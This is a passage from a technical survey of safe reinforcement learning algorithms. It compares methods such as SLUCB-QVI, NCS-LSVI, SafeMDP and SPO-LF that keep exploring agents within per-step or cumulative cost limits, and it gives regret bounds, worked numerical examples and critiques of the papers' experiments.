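Inserting $\alpha$ and cancelling $m$ leaves $(\kappa-1)G\ge 2V$. Since $V$ is at most $H$, it is enough to set

$$\kappa=\frac{2H}{G}+1 .$$

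For a ten-step episode, this gives 41 with a gap of 0.5 and 201 with a gap of 0.1. Both are large for a problem where the total reward cannot exceed 10.

| Safety gap | $\kappa$ for $H=10$ | The bonus alone exceeds 10 until $\beta\lVert\phi\rVert_{A^{-1}}$ falls below | Plays needed if $c_0$ is unknown, for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 0.244 | 590 to 2,358 |
| 0.1 | 201 | 0.050 | 14,737 to 58,946 |

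While the bonus alone exceeds 10, the agent rates nearly every action at the cap and can't tell good ones from bad. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so an agent with the smaller gap needs about 24 times as many readings to leave this phase. Amani and colleagues give a regret bound of order $\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ after $T$ steps. By that bound, the agent with the smaller gap needs about 23 times as many episodes to reach the same average loss. These are worst-case figures, and an actual agent may do much better.

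The last column of the table covers a weaker assumption, that the agent knows $a_0(s)$ is safe but doesn't know its cost. The agent can then play the action repeatedly until the average reading is clearly below the limit. In a run of $K$ episodes, this takes between $16\log K/G^2$ and $64\log K/G^2$ plays for each state at each step of the episode. Because the agent is at a given step only once per episode, 10,000 episodes would not be enough to finish measuring the safe action when the gap $G$ is 0.1, let alone to explore other actions.

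In the simulation of SLUCB-QVI, Amani and colleagues used five features, three steps per episode, a limit of 0.5 and 10,000 episodes, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The agent never broke the limit. As expected, LSVI-UCB obtained more reward when it knew the true cost weights. When they instead ran it without those weights and subtracted a cost penalty from the reward, heavier penalties led to fewer violations and less reward. The environments were synthetic and built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, with very little measurement noise (a standard deviation of 0.01), and the team treated $\beta$ as a tuning parameter. The lack of violations is therefore little evidence of how the method performs when the cost isn't linear.

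### Actions between safe and unknown

The derivation of $\kappa$ assumed that the agent can go part of the way towards an action. Amani and colleagues make this assumption explicit as star-convexity, which requires that, for any action with features $\phi$, every point on the straight line between $\phi_0$ and $\phi$ also belongs to some action in that state. This is weaker than full convexity, which requires the same for the line between any two actions' features.

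Suppose the hospital robot knows that driving along an empty corridor costs 0.2 and has no readings near people. The limit is 0.6, and no weight can exceed 1. Passing a patient at closeness 0.5 could cost up to 0.7, so the robot can't certify it. At closeness 0.4 the cost is at most 0.6, which is allowed. With the noise and settings of the earlier example, 32 readings at closeness 0.4 are enough to certify closeness 0.5, provided the estimated weight is 0.6. A robot on a fixed track that passes patients at closeness 0.5 or not at all has no such intermediate action, so it never takes a first reading near people.

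Amani and colleagues give a counterexample with one state and two safe actions. The agent knows in advance only that the first is safe. The first action has features (1, 0) and a reward of 0, and the second has features (0, 1) and a reward of 1. Cost measurements at (1, 0) don't determine the second weight of the cost function, so the agent repeats the first action forever and its regret grows in proportion to time. The printed example sets the limit at 2, but costs in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that knew this range would know that both actions are safe. Different numbers fix this problem. If the second action costs 0.5 and the limit is 0.8, the agent can't rule out a cost of 1 for that action, so it never tries it.

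An agent can avoid the need for star-convexity by choosing at random between the safe action and an untested one. Its average features then lie between those of the two actions, even if no single action has those features. The variant RSLUCB-QVI works this way. However, it keeps only the expected cost of each random choice within the limit. The action it draws can still exceed the limit, so this guarantee may not be enough for a drug dose or a motor torque.

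Amani and colleagues tested this randomised variant on Frozen Lake, a standard grid game in which the agent crosses a 10 × 10 map to a goal while avoiding dangerous squares. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. The researchers defined the cost of a move as the probability of landing on a dangerous square, set the limit at 0.1, and supplied a safe move for every square. Over ten episodes of 1,000 steps, the agent's success rate and return were fairly close to those of CISR, a method by Turchetta and colleagues in which a teacher intervenes to keep the agent safe. CISR's episodes last 10,000 steps.

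Two features of this test weaken the conclusions one can draw from it. The cost is a sum of transition probabilities, so learning it means learning part of the dynamics, and the two are no longer separate unknowns. The limit is also loose for a long journey. A policy that used the full allowance on each of the 18 moves between opposite corners would encounter danger with probability 0.85.

### The error in the regret proof

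The mistake that Roknilamouki and colleagues found in 2025 is in the part of the proof about the dynamics. The agent regresses on an estimated value of the next state that it computed from the same past data, but the usual concentration inequality only holds for a function fixed in advance. The standard remedy is a covering argument, which proves the inequality for a finite collection of functions chosen so that every value function the algorithm could produce is close to one of them. The error bound depends on the logarithm of the collection's size, so the collection can't be too large.

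Jin and colleagues had shown for LSVI-UCB that if two estimates of future reward differ by at most 0.01 for every action, their maxima over the same set of actions differ by no more than that. The 2021 proof uses this result, although the certified safe set changes with the data.

A one-dimensional example from Roknilamouki and colleagues shows the failure. States are numbered from 1 to $n$, actions are numbers in $[0,\tfrac13]$ or $[\tfrac23,1]$, and action $a$ has value $a$. In state $s$, an action is permitted if $g\,s\,a\le\tau$, where $g$ is the estimated cost weight. With $\tau=0.5$, the best permitted action in state 1 is $\tfrac23$ when $g=0.75$ but $\tfrac13$ when $g=0.76$, so a tiny change in the weight halves the value. Each state $s$ has its own jump, at $g=0.75/s$. Any two weights on opposite sides of a jump give value functions that differ by at least $\tfrac13$ in some state,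 so a collection that approximates all the value functions to within less than $\tfrac16$ needs at least $n$ members. With continuously many states, no finite collection is enough.

The gap between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ causes the jump, and star-convexity rules out such gaps. The repair uses this. To compare two value functions, Roknilamouki and colleagues insert a third, which has the reward estimate of the first and the safety estimate of the second. The third and the second maximise over the same actions, so the old argument applies to them. The third and the first have the same objective but different permitted sets. If the safety estimates differ by $\Delta$, any action permitted under one becomes permitted under the other after the agent moves it towards the known safe action, keeping a fraction of at least

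$$\frac{G}{G+\Delta}$$

of the distance. For $\Delta=0.01$ this fraction is 0.98 with a gap of 0.5, but only 0.91 with a gap of 0.1. A small gap therefore needs a finer collection of functions, and the corrected regret bound has an additional factor of order $\sqrt{\log(1/G)}$.

The correction, which puts the gap inside the logarithm, increases the reward margin by only about 7% with five features, 10,000 episodes, a failure probability of 0.01 and a gap of 0.1. The original work and its correction did establish that a safe agent's regret depends on the geometry of its options, which plays no such role for an unconstrained agent. The corrected algorithm also separates the two kinds of optimism. SLUCB-QVI multiplies the whole reward bonus by $\kappa$, including the part that covers the dynamics. The newer algorithm keeps the ordinary bonus unchanged and adds a term that grows with $H/G$ and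 with only the uncertainty about the cost.

### When the actions fall into separate groups

Star-convexity fails in ordinary situations. Roknilamouki and colleagues describe a car merging into a main road ahead of or behind another vehicle. It can creep forward or accelerate hard, but anything in between ends in a collision, so the line between the two safe options passes through unsafe actions.

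Their algorithm for such cases, NCS-LSVI, makes weaker assumptions about actions far from the known safe action and stronger ones about actions near it. First, every feature vector within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the safe action must be available, as long as it lies in the plane that contains all the features. Second, for any action whose cost is within $\iota$ of the limit, the agent must be able to move back towards the safe action until the cost is $\iota$ below the limit. Elsewhere, the set of available actions can have any shape and may be disconnected.

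In the first phase, which lasts $K'$ episodes, the agent picks random actions at distance $\varepsilon$ from the safe action. These are safe by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because $\varepsilon$ is small relative to the safety gap and the weights have bounded length. By the end of this phase, the agent knows the cost weights well enough that small changes in the estimate no longer move whole islands in or out of the certified set. In the second phase, it explores and exploits much as SLUCB-QVI does. It can then move directly to a distant island, because cost measurements near the safe action also determine the cost of distant actions, as long as the cost is truly linear.

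The regret bound is of order

$$\Big(1+\frac1G\Big)\sqrt{\log\tfrac1G\; d^3H^4K}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\iota^2}$$

after $K$ episodes. The second term accounts for the reward lost in the first phase and does not grow with $K$, but it can be enormous when the safe neighbourhood is small.

Roknilamouki and colleagues tested the algorithm on the merging problem, with three steps per episode and six features (the car's position, velocity and control inputs, in two dimensions each). A pre-trained collision-avoidance module blocked a band of intermediate speeds at the start. The agent had to learn to stay in its lane without knowing how strongly the car responds to its controls, so the uncertainty about cost again came from uncertainty about the dynamics. The regret flattened out with 2,000 exploratory episodes. The car never left its lane, whether the exploratory phase lasted 1, 300 or 2,000 episodes.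 This fits the theory, in which the exploratory phase protects the reward guarantee and the upper cost bound ensures safety.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the length of the exploratory phase. With six features, three steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires more than 19,000 exploratory episodes even at the highest failure probability it allows. That is almost ten times the number used in the simulation. The description of the simulation is also inconsistent, since it gives a total of 1,000 episodes, fewer than the exploratory phase alone. When the researchers removed the other vehicle, the options became star-convex, and the agent learned well with no exploratory phase.

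### Is a known safe action necessary?

Without any prior information, an agent can't guarantee that it will respect a per-step limit for even one step. Suppose a state offers one safe and one unsafe action, and the agent can't tell which is which. However it chooses, in one of the two possible cases it breaks the limit with probability at least one half.

Roknilamouki and colleagues attribute this necessity, for every state, to a theorem by Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. The theorem is about something else. It shows that any safe algorithm has a regret of at least

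$$\max\Big\{\frac{dH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\ \frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2}\Big\}$$

once $K$ is large enough, where $\Delta_c$ is a form of the safety gap. For ten-step episodes, the second part comes to 1.7 with a gap of 0.5, 42 with a gap of 0.1 and about 4,200 with a gap of 0.01. So a safe starting point that is barely below the limit is almost as bad as none. The need for a starting point at all is something Shi and colleagues argue in a sentence: without one, the agent cannot avoid unsafe states and actions in its first episode.

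The known algorithms have regret that grows as $\sqrt K$ divided by the gap, whereas in the lower bound the gap appears only in a part that doesn't grow with $K$. The lower bound therefore proves that a small gap must cause some regret, but whether it must cause as much as these algorithms incur is still an open question.

SLUCB-QVI needs a safe action in every state, because it assumes that no state is unsafe in itself and the dynamics may lead anywhere. Shi and colleagues treat the harder case in which some states have no safe action, so a harmless move now can lead to a violation two steps later. Their agent starts with a known safe subgraph, a set of states and actions that it can follow to the end of the episode without leaving the set or breaking the limit. It does not need a safe action in states outside the subgraph.

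From there the algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backwards. It certifies an action only if, for every possible next state, the upper cost bound is within the limit and the state is already on the certified list for the following step. Wachi and Sui required a safe way back under deterministic transitions, and LSVI-NEW extends this idea to random ones. The agent must know in advance which next states are possible after each action, but not their probabilities. If it overlooks a possible state, it might enter an unsafe one, and if it includes an impossible state, it might permanently reject the best action.

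Uncertainty about later steps can also keep the agent from taking the first one. The robot may know that entering a ward is harmless and still stay outside because it hasn't certified the actions it would take there. LSVI-NEW therefore gives bonuses for uncertainty about the current transition, later parts of the route and the first step. Its regret with these bonuses is of order $dH^3\sqrt{dK}/\Delta_c$, under further assumptions such as star-convexity and rewards that change smoothly with the features.

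### Learning the cost by breaking the limit

An agent that is allowed some violations doesn't need a safe starting point. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, assume that every state has a safe action but that the agent doesn't know which one. The cost and the dynamics are unknown, as in SLUCB-QVI.

Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, reverses the treatment of uncertainty. It estimates the cost optimistically, by subtracting a margin, so an untried action counts as safe until readings show otherwise. In each state it picks the action that maximises

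$$\hat Q(s,a)-Z\,\big[\hat c(s,a)-\tau\big]_+ ,$$

where $\hat Q$ is the optimistic estimate of future reward, $\hat c$ the optimistic cost and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The penalty weight $Z$ rises with every violation the agent observes, and in episode $k$ it is always close to $k$ or higher. By episode 1,000, an action whose optimistic cost exceeds the limit by 0.01 loses about ten points, which is as much as a whole ten-step episode can yield. The agent thus tries doubtful actions early and drops them once the data turn against them. It has no need to creep outwards from a safe point, so the algorithm doesn't rely on star-convexity either.

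Wei and colleagues add up every excess over the limit, without subtracting the amounts by which other steps stay below it. If an agent exceeds the limit by 1 in half of 100 episodes and stays 1 below it in the others, their total violation is 50, whereas it would be 0 if cancellation were allowed. For linear costs, they bound this total by order $H\sqrt{dK}$, with regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$. They also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{HK}$ on the violation, so growth with $\sqrt K$ is the best possible in their setting.

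If we ignore constants and logarithms, the total violation with five features and ten steps is about 2,200 after 10,000 episodes and 22,000 after a million. As the total rises, the average per episode falls from 0.22 to 0.022. This may be acceptable for a recommendation system or a simulated robot. On a hospital ward, most of the harm would come early, and a bound on the total doesn't limit how bad the worst single action is.

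### A known safe policy for a cumulative limit

Under a cumulative constraint the agent needs less to start with, because it can spread risk over episodes or over random choices between policies. A single policy whose expected total cost $c_0$ is known to lie strictly below the limit $b$ will do. Suppose that policy costs 0.7, the limit is 1.0, and the upper cost bound of a promising new policy is 1.3. If the agent chooses the new policy with probability one half at the start of each episode, the expected cost is at most $0.5\times0.7+0.5\times1.3=1.0$. In general, the permitted probability is

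$$\frac{b-c_0}{\bar J_c-c_0},$$

so a larger distance between the known policy and the limit lets the agent explore faster. This is the partial step of SLUCB-QVI again, except that mixtures of policies always exist and no assumption about the shape of the action set is necessary.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an algorithm, OptPess-LP, for problems with finitely many states and actions. The agent is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, and its pessimism has to cover errors in both the estimated dynamics and the estimated cost. It plays the known safe policy whenever it can't certify another one. With high probability, every policy it plays has an expected cost within the limit. Its regret over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt K$, multiplied by a factor that rises as the known policy's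 expected cost gets closer to the limit.

*DOPE: Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Bura and colleagues (2022), also starts from a known safe policy and avoids all violations with high probability. Its analysis focuses on unknown dynamics. DOPE uses a pessimistic constraint, a reward bonus and an optimistic choice among plausible transition models. Its regret over $K$ episodes is of order $|S|\sqrt{|A|K}$ for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, ignoring the episode length and the distance to the limit. The bound for OptPess-LP grows with $|S|^{1.5}$, so with 1,000 states DOPE's bound is smaller by a factor of about 32.

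Liu and colleagues also consider the case where a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know it. Their second algorithm then keeps the total violation below a constant that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. LSVI-AE's $\sqrt K$ bound counts violations differently, so the constant bound isn't necessarily a stronger guarantee. In Liu and colleagues' total, an episode below the limit can offset an earlier one above it. Wei and colleagues point out that methods of this type usually target a total that allows such offsetting, which is why they rejected the approach for limits on single actions.

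The methods from 2025 still assume a safe start. NCS-LSVI requires a safe action in every state, and the work on episode-wise safety requires a policy strictly within the limit.

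## What can be inferred about states and actions never tried?

Under the linear cost model, a cost reading from an empty corridor helps to certify that driving past a patient is safe, because the same weights apply in both places. If no designer can name features whose weights stay the same across states, the agent needs another reason to treat an untried state like a tried one, the simplest being that the two are close together.

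Most papers on this topic write the per-step constraint as $g(s)\ge h$. For a cost $c$ between 0 and 1 with limit $\tau$, the safety function $g$ is $1-c$ and the threshold $h$ is $1-\tau$.

### A cap on how fast safety changes

A function is Lipschitz continuous if some constant $L$ limits how much its value can differ between two states, in proportion to their distance:

$$|g(s)-g(s')|\le L\,d(s,s').$$

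Suppose a robot must keep its safety at 0.5 or higher, and safety changes by at most 0.1 per metre. The robot takes a reading of 0.9 with an error of at most 0.1. The true safety there is at least 0.8, which is 0.3 above the threshold, so every point within 3 metres is safe. The robot can drive to the edge of this circle, take another reading and work out a new safe circle around that point.

The circles are smaller near danger. A reading of 0.65 with the same error guarantees a safety of only 0.55, which certifies the area within half a metre. On a map with one-metre squares, this adds no new square, so the robot stops even if the next square is safe. No reading can certify anything more than 5 metres away, because even if safety is measured perfectly as 1, it might fall below 0.5 beyond that distance. Covering a large area therefore takes many readings. A circle with a 3-metre radius covers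 about 28 square metres, so a floor of 2,800 square metres needs roughly 100 readings even if the circles don't overlap.

The Lipschitz bound also can't combine readings. If two readings of 0.9 are 8 metres apart, each guarantees a safety of only 0.4 at the midpoint, and both together guarantee no more, although most people would guess that the midpoint is safe. To use both readings, the agent needs a model of which safety functions are likely.

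### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any readings, it gives the safety of every state a normal distribution. A kernel $k(s,s')$ specifies how strongly the safety values of two states vary together, so choosing a kernel means stating in advance which states are similar. A common choice is

$$k(s,s')=v\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d(s,s')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

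where $v$ is the variance before any data, and the length-scale $\ell$ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance.

After $t$ readings $y_t$ with noise of standard deviation $R$, let $K_t$ be the matrix of kernel values between the measured states, and $k_t(s)$ the vector of kernel values between those states and a new state $s$. If the prior mean is zero, the updated (posterior) mean and variance at $s$ are

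$$\mu_t(s)=k_t(s)^\top(K_t+R^2I)^{-1}y_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2(s)=k(s,s)-k_t(s)^\top(K_t+R^2I)^{-1}k_t(s).$$

(If the kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, this is the ridge regression of the linear cost model.) The agent certifies a state if the lower confidence bound

$$l_t(s)=\mu_t(s)-\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(s)$$

is at least $h$.

To compare this with the Lipschitz example, suppose safety has a prior mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.2. The length-scale is 5 metres, the noise is 0.05, and the margin is two standard deviations. The robot takes one reading of 0.9.

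| Distance from the reading | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 2 m | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 4 m | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 8 m | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

From this reading, the robot can certify everything within about 3.9 metres as safe. If it then reaches a point 8 metres away by another route and measures 0.9 again, the lower bound at the midpoint rises from 0.49 to 0.75.

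The true safety function is fixed, not drawn at random, so a guarantee needs a further assumption. The usual assumption limits the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. Functions that are smooth, as measured by the kernel, have a small norm. Someone has to supply this limit. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that too high a value makes the agent overly cautious and too low a value may make it unsafe.

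### SafeMDP: a way in and a way out

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm for an agent that explores without a reward. The agent knows the dynamics, which are deterministic, but not the safety function. It starts in a set of states that it knows are safe and can move between freely.

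For an agent that has to travel, clearing the threshold is not enough. Suppose a robot can roll down a ramp into a basement, but the ramp is too steep to climb. The basement floor is flat and safe, yet a robot that enters it is trapped there and learns nothing more about the rest of the building. SafeMDP therefore admits a new state only if it meets three conditions:

- A lower confidence bound at some state already in the set, minus $L$ times the distance, is at least $h$.
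- The agent can reach the new state in one step from the set.
- The agent can get back to the set through states that clear the threshold.

To check whether the agent can return, the algorithm starts with the states already in the set. It adds every state above the threshold from which a single action leads into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. It never adds the basement floor, because no action leads out of it.

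To decide where to measure, the agent considers only expanders, which are admitted states where a very good reading would let it certify at least one new state. It picks the one with the widest confidence interval, takes the shortest safe path there, measures, and updates the Gaussian process. It stops when no expander's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and after finitely many readings it has certified every state that it could certify if it knew the safety of its current set to within $\epsilon$. Turchetta and colleagues believed this was the first proof of complete exploration under a safety constraint in such a problem. The exploration is complete only in a narrow sense, because the agent never enters a safe area that it can reach only through an unsafe one, or a safe area that it can't leave.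 It may also leave safe squares near the threshold unvisited, and if the map is so coarse that $L$ times one step exceeds the available margin, it never leaves its starting set.

### The rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the safety threshold at 25°. A Gaussian process with a length-scale of 14.5 metres modelled the height of the ground. The safety of a move depended on the height difference, so the rover could roll down into a crater but was not allowed to climb out.

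The researchers modeled the rover's transitions as if Mars were flat, so every square was reachable. Whether the rover could climb a slope is a question about the dynamics, but they included it in the safety function so that they could estimate it with the Gaussian process.

Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach, without taking an unsafe action. A version without the return condition soon reached a place with no safe path onwards. A version without the safety condition crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random. A version that ignored expanders and always measured the most uncertain safe move stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

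The test doesn't confirm the theorem, because the rover used much narrower margins. The theorem sets

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits the squared norm and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ readings can provide about the safety function. After 525 readings, with a 5% chance of failure, the margin would be more than 1,000 posterior standard deviations, and the rover could not certify a single move. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2 instead, which makes the margin about 1.4 standard deviations. They also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration on this map. A rover that has just landed has no such map to tune on.

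### Stopping once the reward no longer justifies exploring

SafeMDP maps the safe region regardless of reward. Wachi and Sui added an unknown reward, modelled with a second Gaussian process, and kept the known deterministic dynamics. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the certified region as SafeMDP does, then fixes the region and searches it for reward, using an optimistic estimate of the reward in each state. Separating the phases simplifies the second, because the agent can ignore uncertainty about safety as long as it stays in the region.

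The disadvantage is that the agent may spend most of its time certifying states it will never use. To avoid this, Wachi and Sui proposed a stopping test called ES². For this test, the agent assumes that every possibly safe state is safe. It assigns the lowest plausible reward to states it has certified and the highest plausible reward to the others. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the certified region, exploring further can't produce a better plan, and the agent moves on to the second phase.

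Suppose the best certified state yields at least 5 per step and an uncertified one might yield 6. Under ES², the agent keeps exploring. P-ES², a more practical variant, multiplies the uncertified state's possible reward by the probability that the state is safe. If that probability is one half, the state counts for at most 3, so the agent stops. The agent might therefore miss a state that was safe and did yield 6, so P-ES² has no guarantee about reward, although neither stopping test affects safety.

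With full exploration or with ES², the agent stays safe with high probability, and after a finite number of steps its reward is close to that of the best policy in the safely reachable region. That region has the same limits as in SafeMDP, so the comparison excludes rewards the agent can't reach safely, such as a rich deposit on the far side of a crater.

Wachi and Sui tested the algorithms on a 40 × 30 grid of Martian terrain with a randomly generated smooth reward. The table gives each agent's reward as a share of what an agent with full knowledge collected.

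| Agent | Share of the full-knowledge reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP (an earlier method from 2018) | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |

SNO-MDP's advantage came from early stopping. Without it, separating the two phases was not enough, and SNO-MDP collected less reward than the earlier method, which has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. All five agents avoided unsafe actions, so the test provides little evidence about which is safest. It again used a fixed $\beta_t$ of 2.

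### Features seen from a distance

Smoothness is a poor assumption in traffic, where a spot can be safe while the one next to it is occupied by a pedestrian. A robot with a camera doesn't need that assumption in that case, because it can see the pedestrian. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) uses such sensor data in an algorithm called SPO-LF.

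The agent does not know in advance which features each state has. It sees the features of all states within sensor range, but it measures safety and reward only where it stands. Safety follows a generalised linear model,

$$g(s)=\mu\big(\langle\phi(s),\theta\rangle\big),$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown weight vector and $\mu$ is a known increasing function. If $\mu$ is the identity, this is a linear model. With an S-shaped logistic curve for $\mu$, safety can drop sharply when a hazard comes near. The dynamics are again known and deterministic.

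The agent estimates $\theta$ from the places it has visited and applies the estimate to places it can see. The margin has the same form as in the linear cost model. A place outside sensor range could have any features, so the agent treats it as unsafe when choosing a move and as possibly safe when planning ahead. Reward depends on the same features through its own weights, so each reading gives information about both safety and reward, and the agent doesn't need separate phases. In early trials, however, the agent tended to settle in a poor spot when its preferred destination was not certified safe. Wachi and colleagues added a rule that sends it to the certified states with the most uncertainty whenever this happens.

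With this method, the agent provably stays safe with high probability and eventually collects nearly the best reward. Unlike SafeMDP, the method does not guarantee that the agent finds the whole safe region. The agent explores only as much as the search for reward requires.

On a 25 × 25 grid with five features and a 7 × 7 field of view, SPO-LF took no unsafe actions. An agent with the same model but no safety constraint took 3.4 on average, and a random agent took 49. A larger field of view sped up learning. SPO-LF also needed much less computation than a Gaussian process method, which didn't finish in a reasonable time on a 150 × 150 grid. The researchers generated this world from the linear model, though, so the agent's assumption was guaranteed to hold.

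Their other test, in a standard simulator called Safety-Gym, is more realistic. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards that it detected with a distance sensor. Over 200 runs, SPO-LF took no unsafe actions and earned about as much reward as three widely used methods, all of which entered hazards while learning. The team used the logistic curve here and gave every agent 40 initial samples. For that curve, with five features, noise of 0.1, a weight vector of length 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the safety theorem requires more than 54,000 samples. For a linear model, it requires none. The absence of unsafe actions in this test is therefore encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

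### When the agent can slip

In all these methods, a move always ends where the agent intended. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to moves with random outcomes, such as those of a rover that skids on sand. The agent knows the probability of each outcome of a move but not the safety function, which it models with a Gaussian process.

When the outcomes of actions are random, no fixed route back to the certified set is certain to work. In the version for finitely many states, a state counts as returnable if the agent has an action there that can't take it outside the returnable states and has some chance of bringing it closer to the certified set. Suppose a rover is on a patch of ice, and each attempt to get off succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it at another safe spot on the ice. The chance that it is still there after ten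 attempts is under 3%, and if it keeps trying, it gets off with probability 1. If an attempt could also end in a hole, even with a probability of one in a million, the rover isn't allowed to take that action.

This strictness is impossible in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, where a skid could in principle end anywhere. Shinde and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of safety values across the places where the robot might land, and require a confidence bound for that distribution to exceed the threshold. They drop the guarantee that the robot can return, so it can get stuck. To protect it between certified points, they raise the threshold by half the change in safety that the Lipschitz constant allows over the longest move. If the longest move is 2 metres and safety can change by 0.1 per metre, a threshold of 0.5 would rise to 0.6.

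A stuck robot can also lower its confidence requirement by 1% at a time, down to a set minimum. After 50 reductions, its margin is about 61% of the original. This gets the robot moving again, but at a higher risk than the user first accepted.

In part of the work by Shinde and colleagues, a robot arm must push bottles of unknown weight and friction across a table without tipping them over. Once a bottle moves, earlier readings no longer match its position. They therefore describe the arm's position relative to the bottle, so that a push from the left at the base counts as the same situation anywhere on the table. A reading from one place can then inform predictions at another, even when the two are so far apart that the kernel alone would treat them as unrelated.

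### The practice tightrope

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) transfers knowledge about dynamics instead. The method assumes that the immediately dangerous state-action pairs are known, so there is no safety cost to estimate. But the effects of actions are unknown, and a harmless action may make a dangerous one unavoidable later.

Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers. A step has the same effect on the walker's position on either rope. To express this, the designer gives the agent an analogy with two parts. A function $\alpha$ matches each outcome on one rope with the equivalent outcome on the other. A number $\Delta$ limits how far the two sets of outcome probabilities can differ in total:

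$$\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-P(\alpha(s')\mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\big|\le\Delta .$$

The agent must also know a probability $p_{\min}$ such that every possible outcome has at least this probability. Without it, no amount of practice could rule out a very rare fall. Suppose $p_{\min}$ is 0.05 and the two ropes behave identically. If a fall were possible, the chance of avoiding one in 90 practice steps would be below 1%, so 90 steps without a fall rule it out with 99% confidence. If the probabilities on the two ropes may differ by up to 0.0125, a possible fall on the high rope could have a probability of only 0.0375 on the practice rope, and the walker needs 121 steps without a fall for the same confidence. Roderick and colleagues require an analogy at least this close ($\Delta\le p_{\min}/4$) for every step on the way back to the safe set. LSVI-NEW, from the previous section, needs the possible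 next states as input, whereas this agent can learn them by practising.

Roderick and colleagues' algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), plans an optimistic route to the goal and follows it if every state-action pair on it is certified as safe. Otherwise, it identifies the uncertified pairs on the edge of the safe set that the route needs, and tries only their analogues. With high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and it performs clearly worse than the best safe policy on only a finite number of steps. They stress that a high probability of safety at each step would be a much weaker guarantee. With an independent 0.1% risk per step, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

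ASE reached no unsafe states in tests on a simple platform game and a grid world of islands surrounded by danger, where the agent can jump from one island to the next. Three standard algorithms that used the same analogies without a safety constraint reached, on average, between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states in the grid world and between 83 and 768 in the game. Safe versions of two of these algorithms, and a version of ASE that expands its safe set in all directions, provide a more informative comparison because the standard algorithms made no attempt to be safe. These versions also avoided danger, but took many more poor actions before finding a good policy.

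The platform game shows an advantage of analogies over smoothness. Two situations there are analogous if they differ only in horizontal position, with the same action and type of surface. An agent can therefore practise a jump on one stretch of ice and use the skill on another, however far apart they are. In the grid world, by contrast, analogous states had to be near each other. The agent never takes a step that has no close analogue within the safe set, and it never visits an island that it can't leave.

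### Other uses of Gaussian processes since 2025

Several newer methods use Gaussian processes to model something other than which places are safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the dynamics. The agent samples possible dynamics functions from the Gaussian process and accepts only policies that satisfy the constraints under all of them. With enough samples, at least one is close to the true dynamics, so the policy is also safe in reality. The proof can require many samples, but far fewer were enough in practice.

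*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) addresses the case where a controller can't certify any action as safe. SafeMDP avoids this by planning a way back in advance. Here, the controller instead chooses the actions from which it can learn the most useful information about the system, so that it can find a safe action before it leaves the safe set. This is provably safe with high probability if the controller can take measurements fast enough. A hospital robot might be able to do so for its own motors, but not for a drug whose effects take hours to appear.

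For a cumulative constraint, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares whole policies. The user gives a trained policy a target total reward and total cost, but the actual totals may differ. A Gaussian process learns the relation between the targets and the actual totals, so each trial is informative about similar targets. Errors in the cost and the dynamics both affect the measured totals, so the model accounts for them together but can't show which state or action made a policy exceed the cost limit.

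## How many samples are needed to satisfy a constraint?

The most direct way to find out whether a policy meets a cumulative limit is to run it, add up the costs in each episode and average the totals. This average reflects both the true costs and the true dynamics, so the tester doesn't need a model of either. Finding a good policy takes far more data, because the agent has to predict the cost of policies it has never run.

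### Checking one policy

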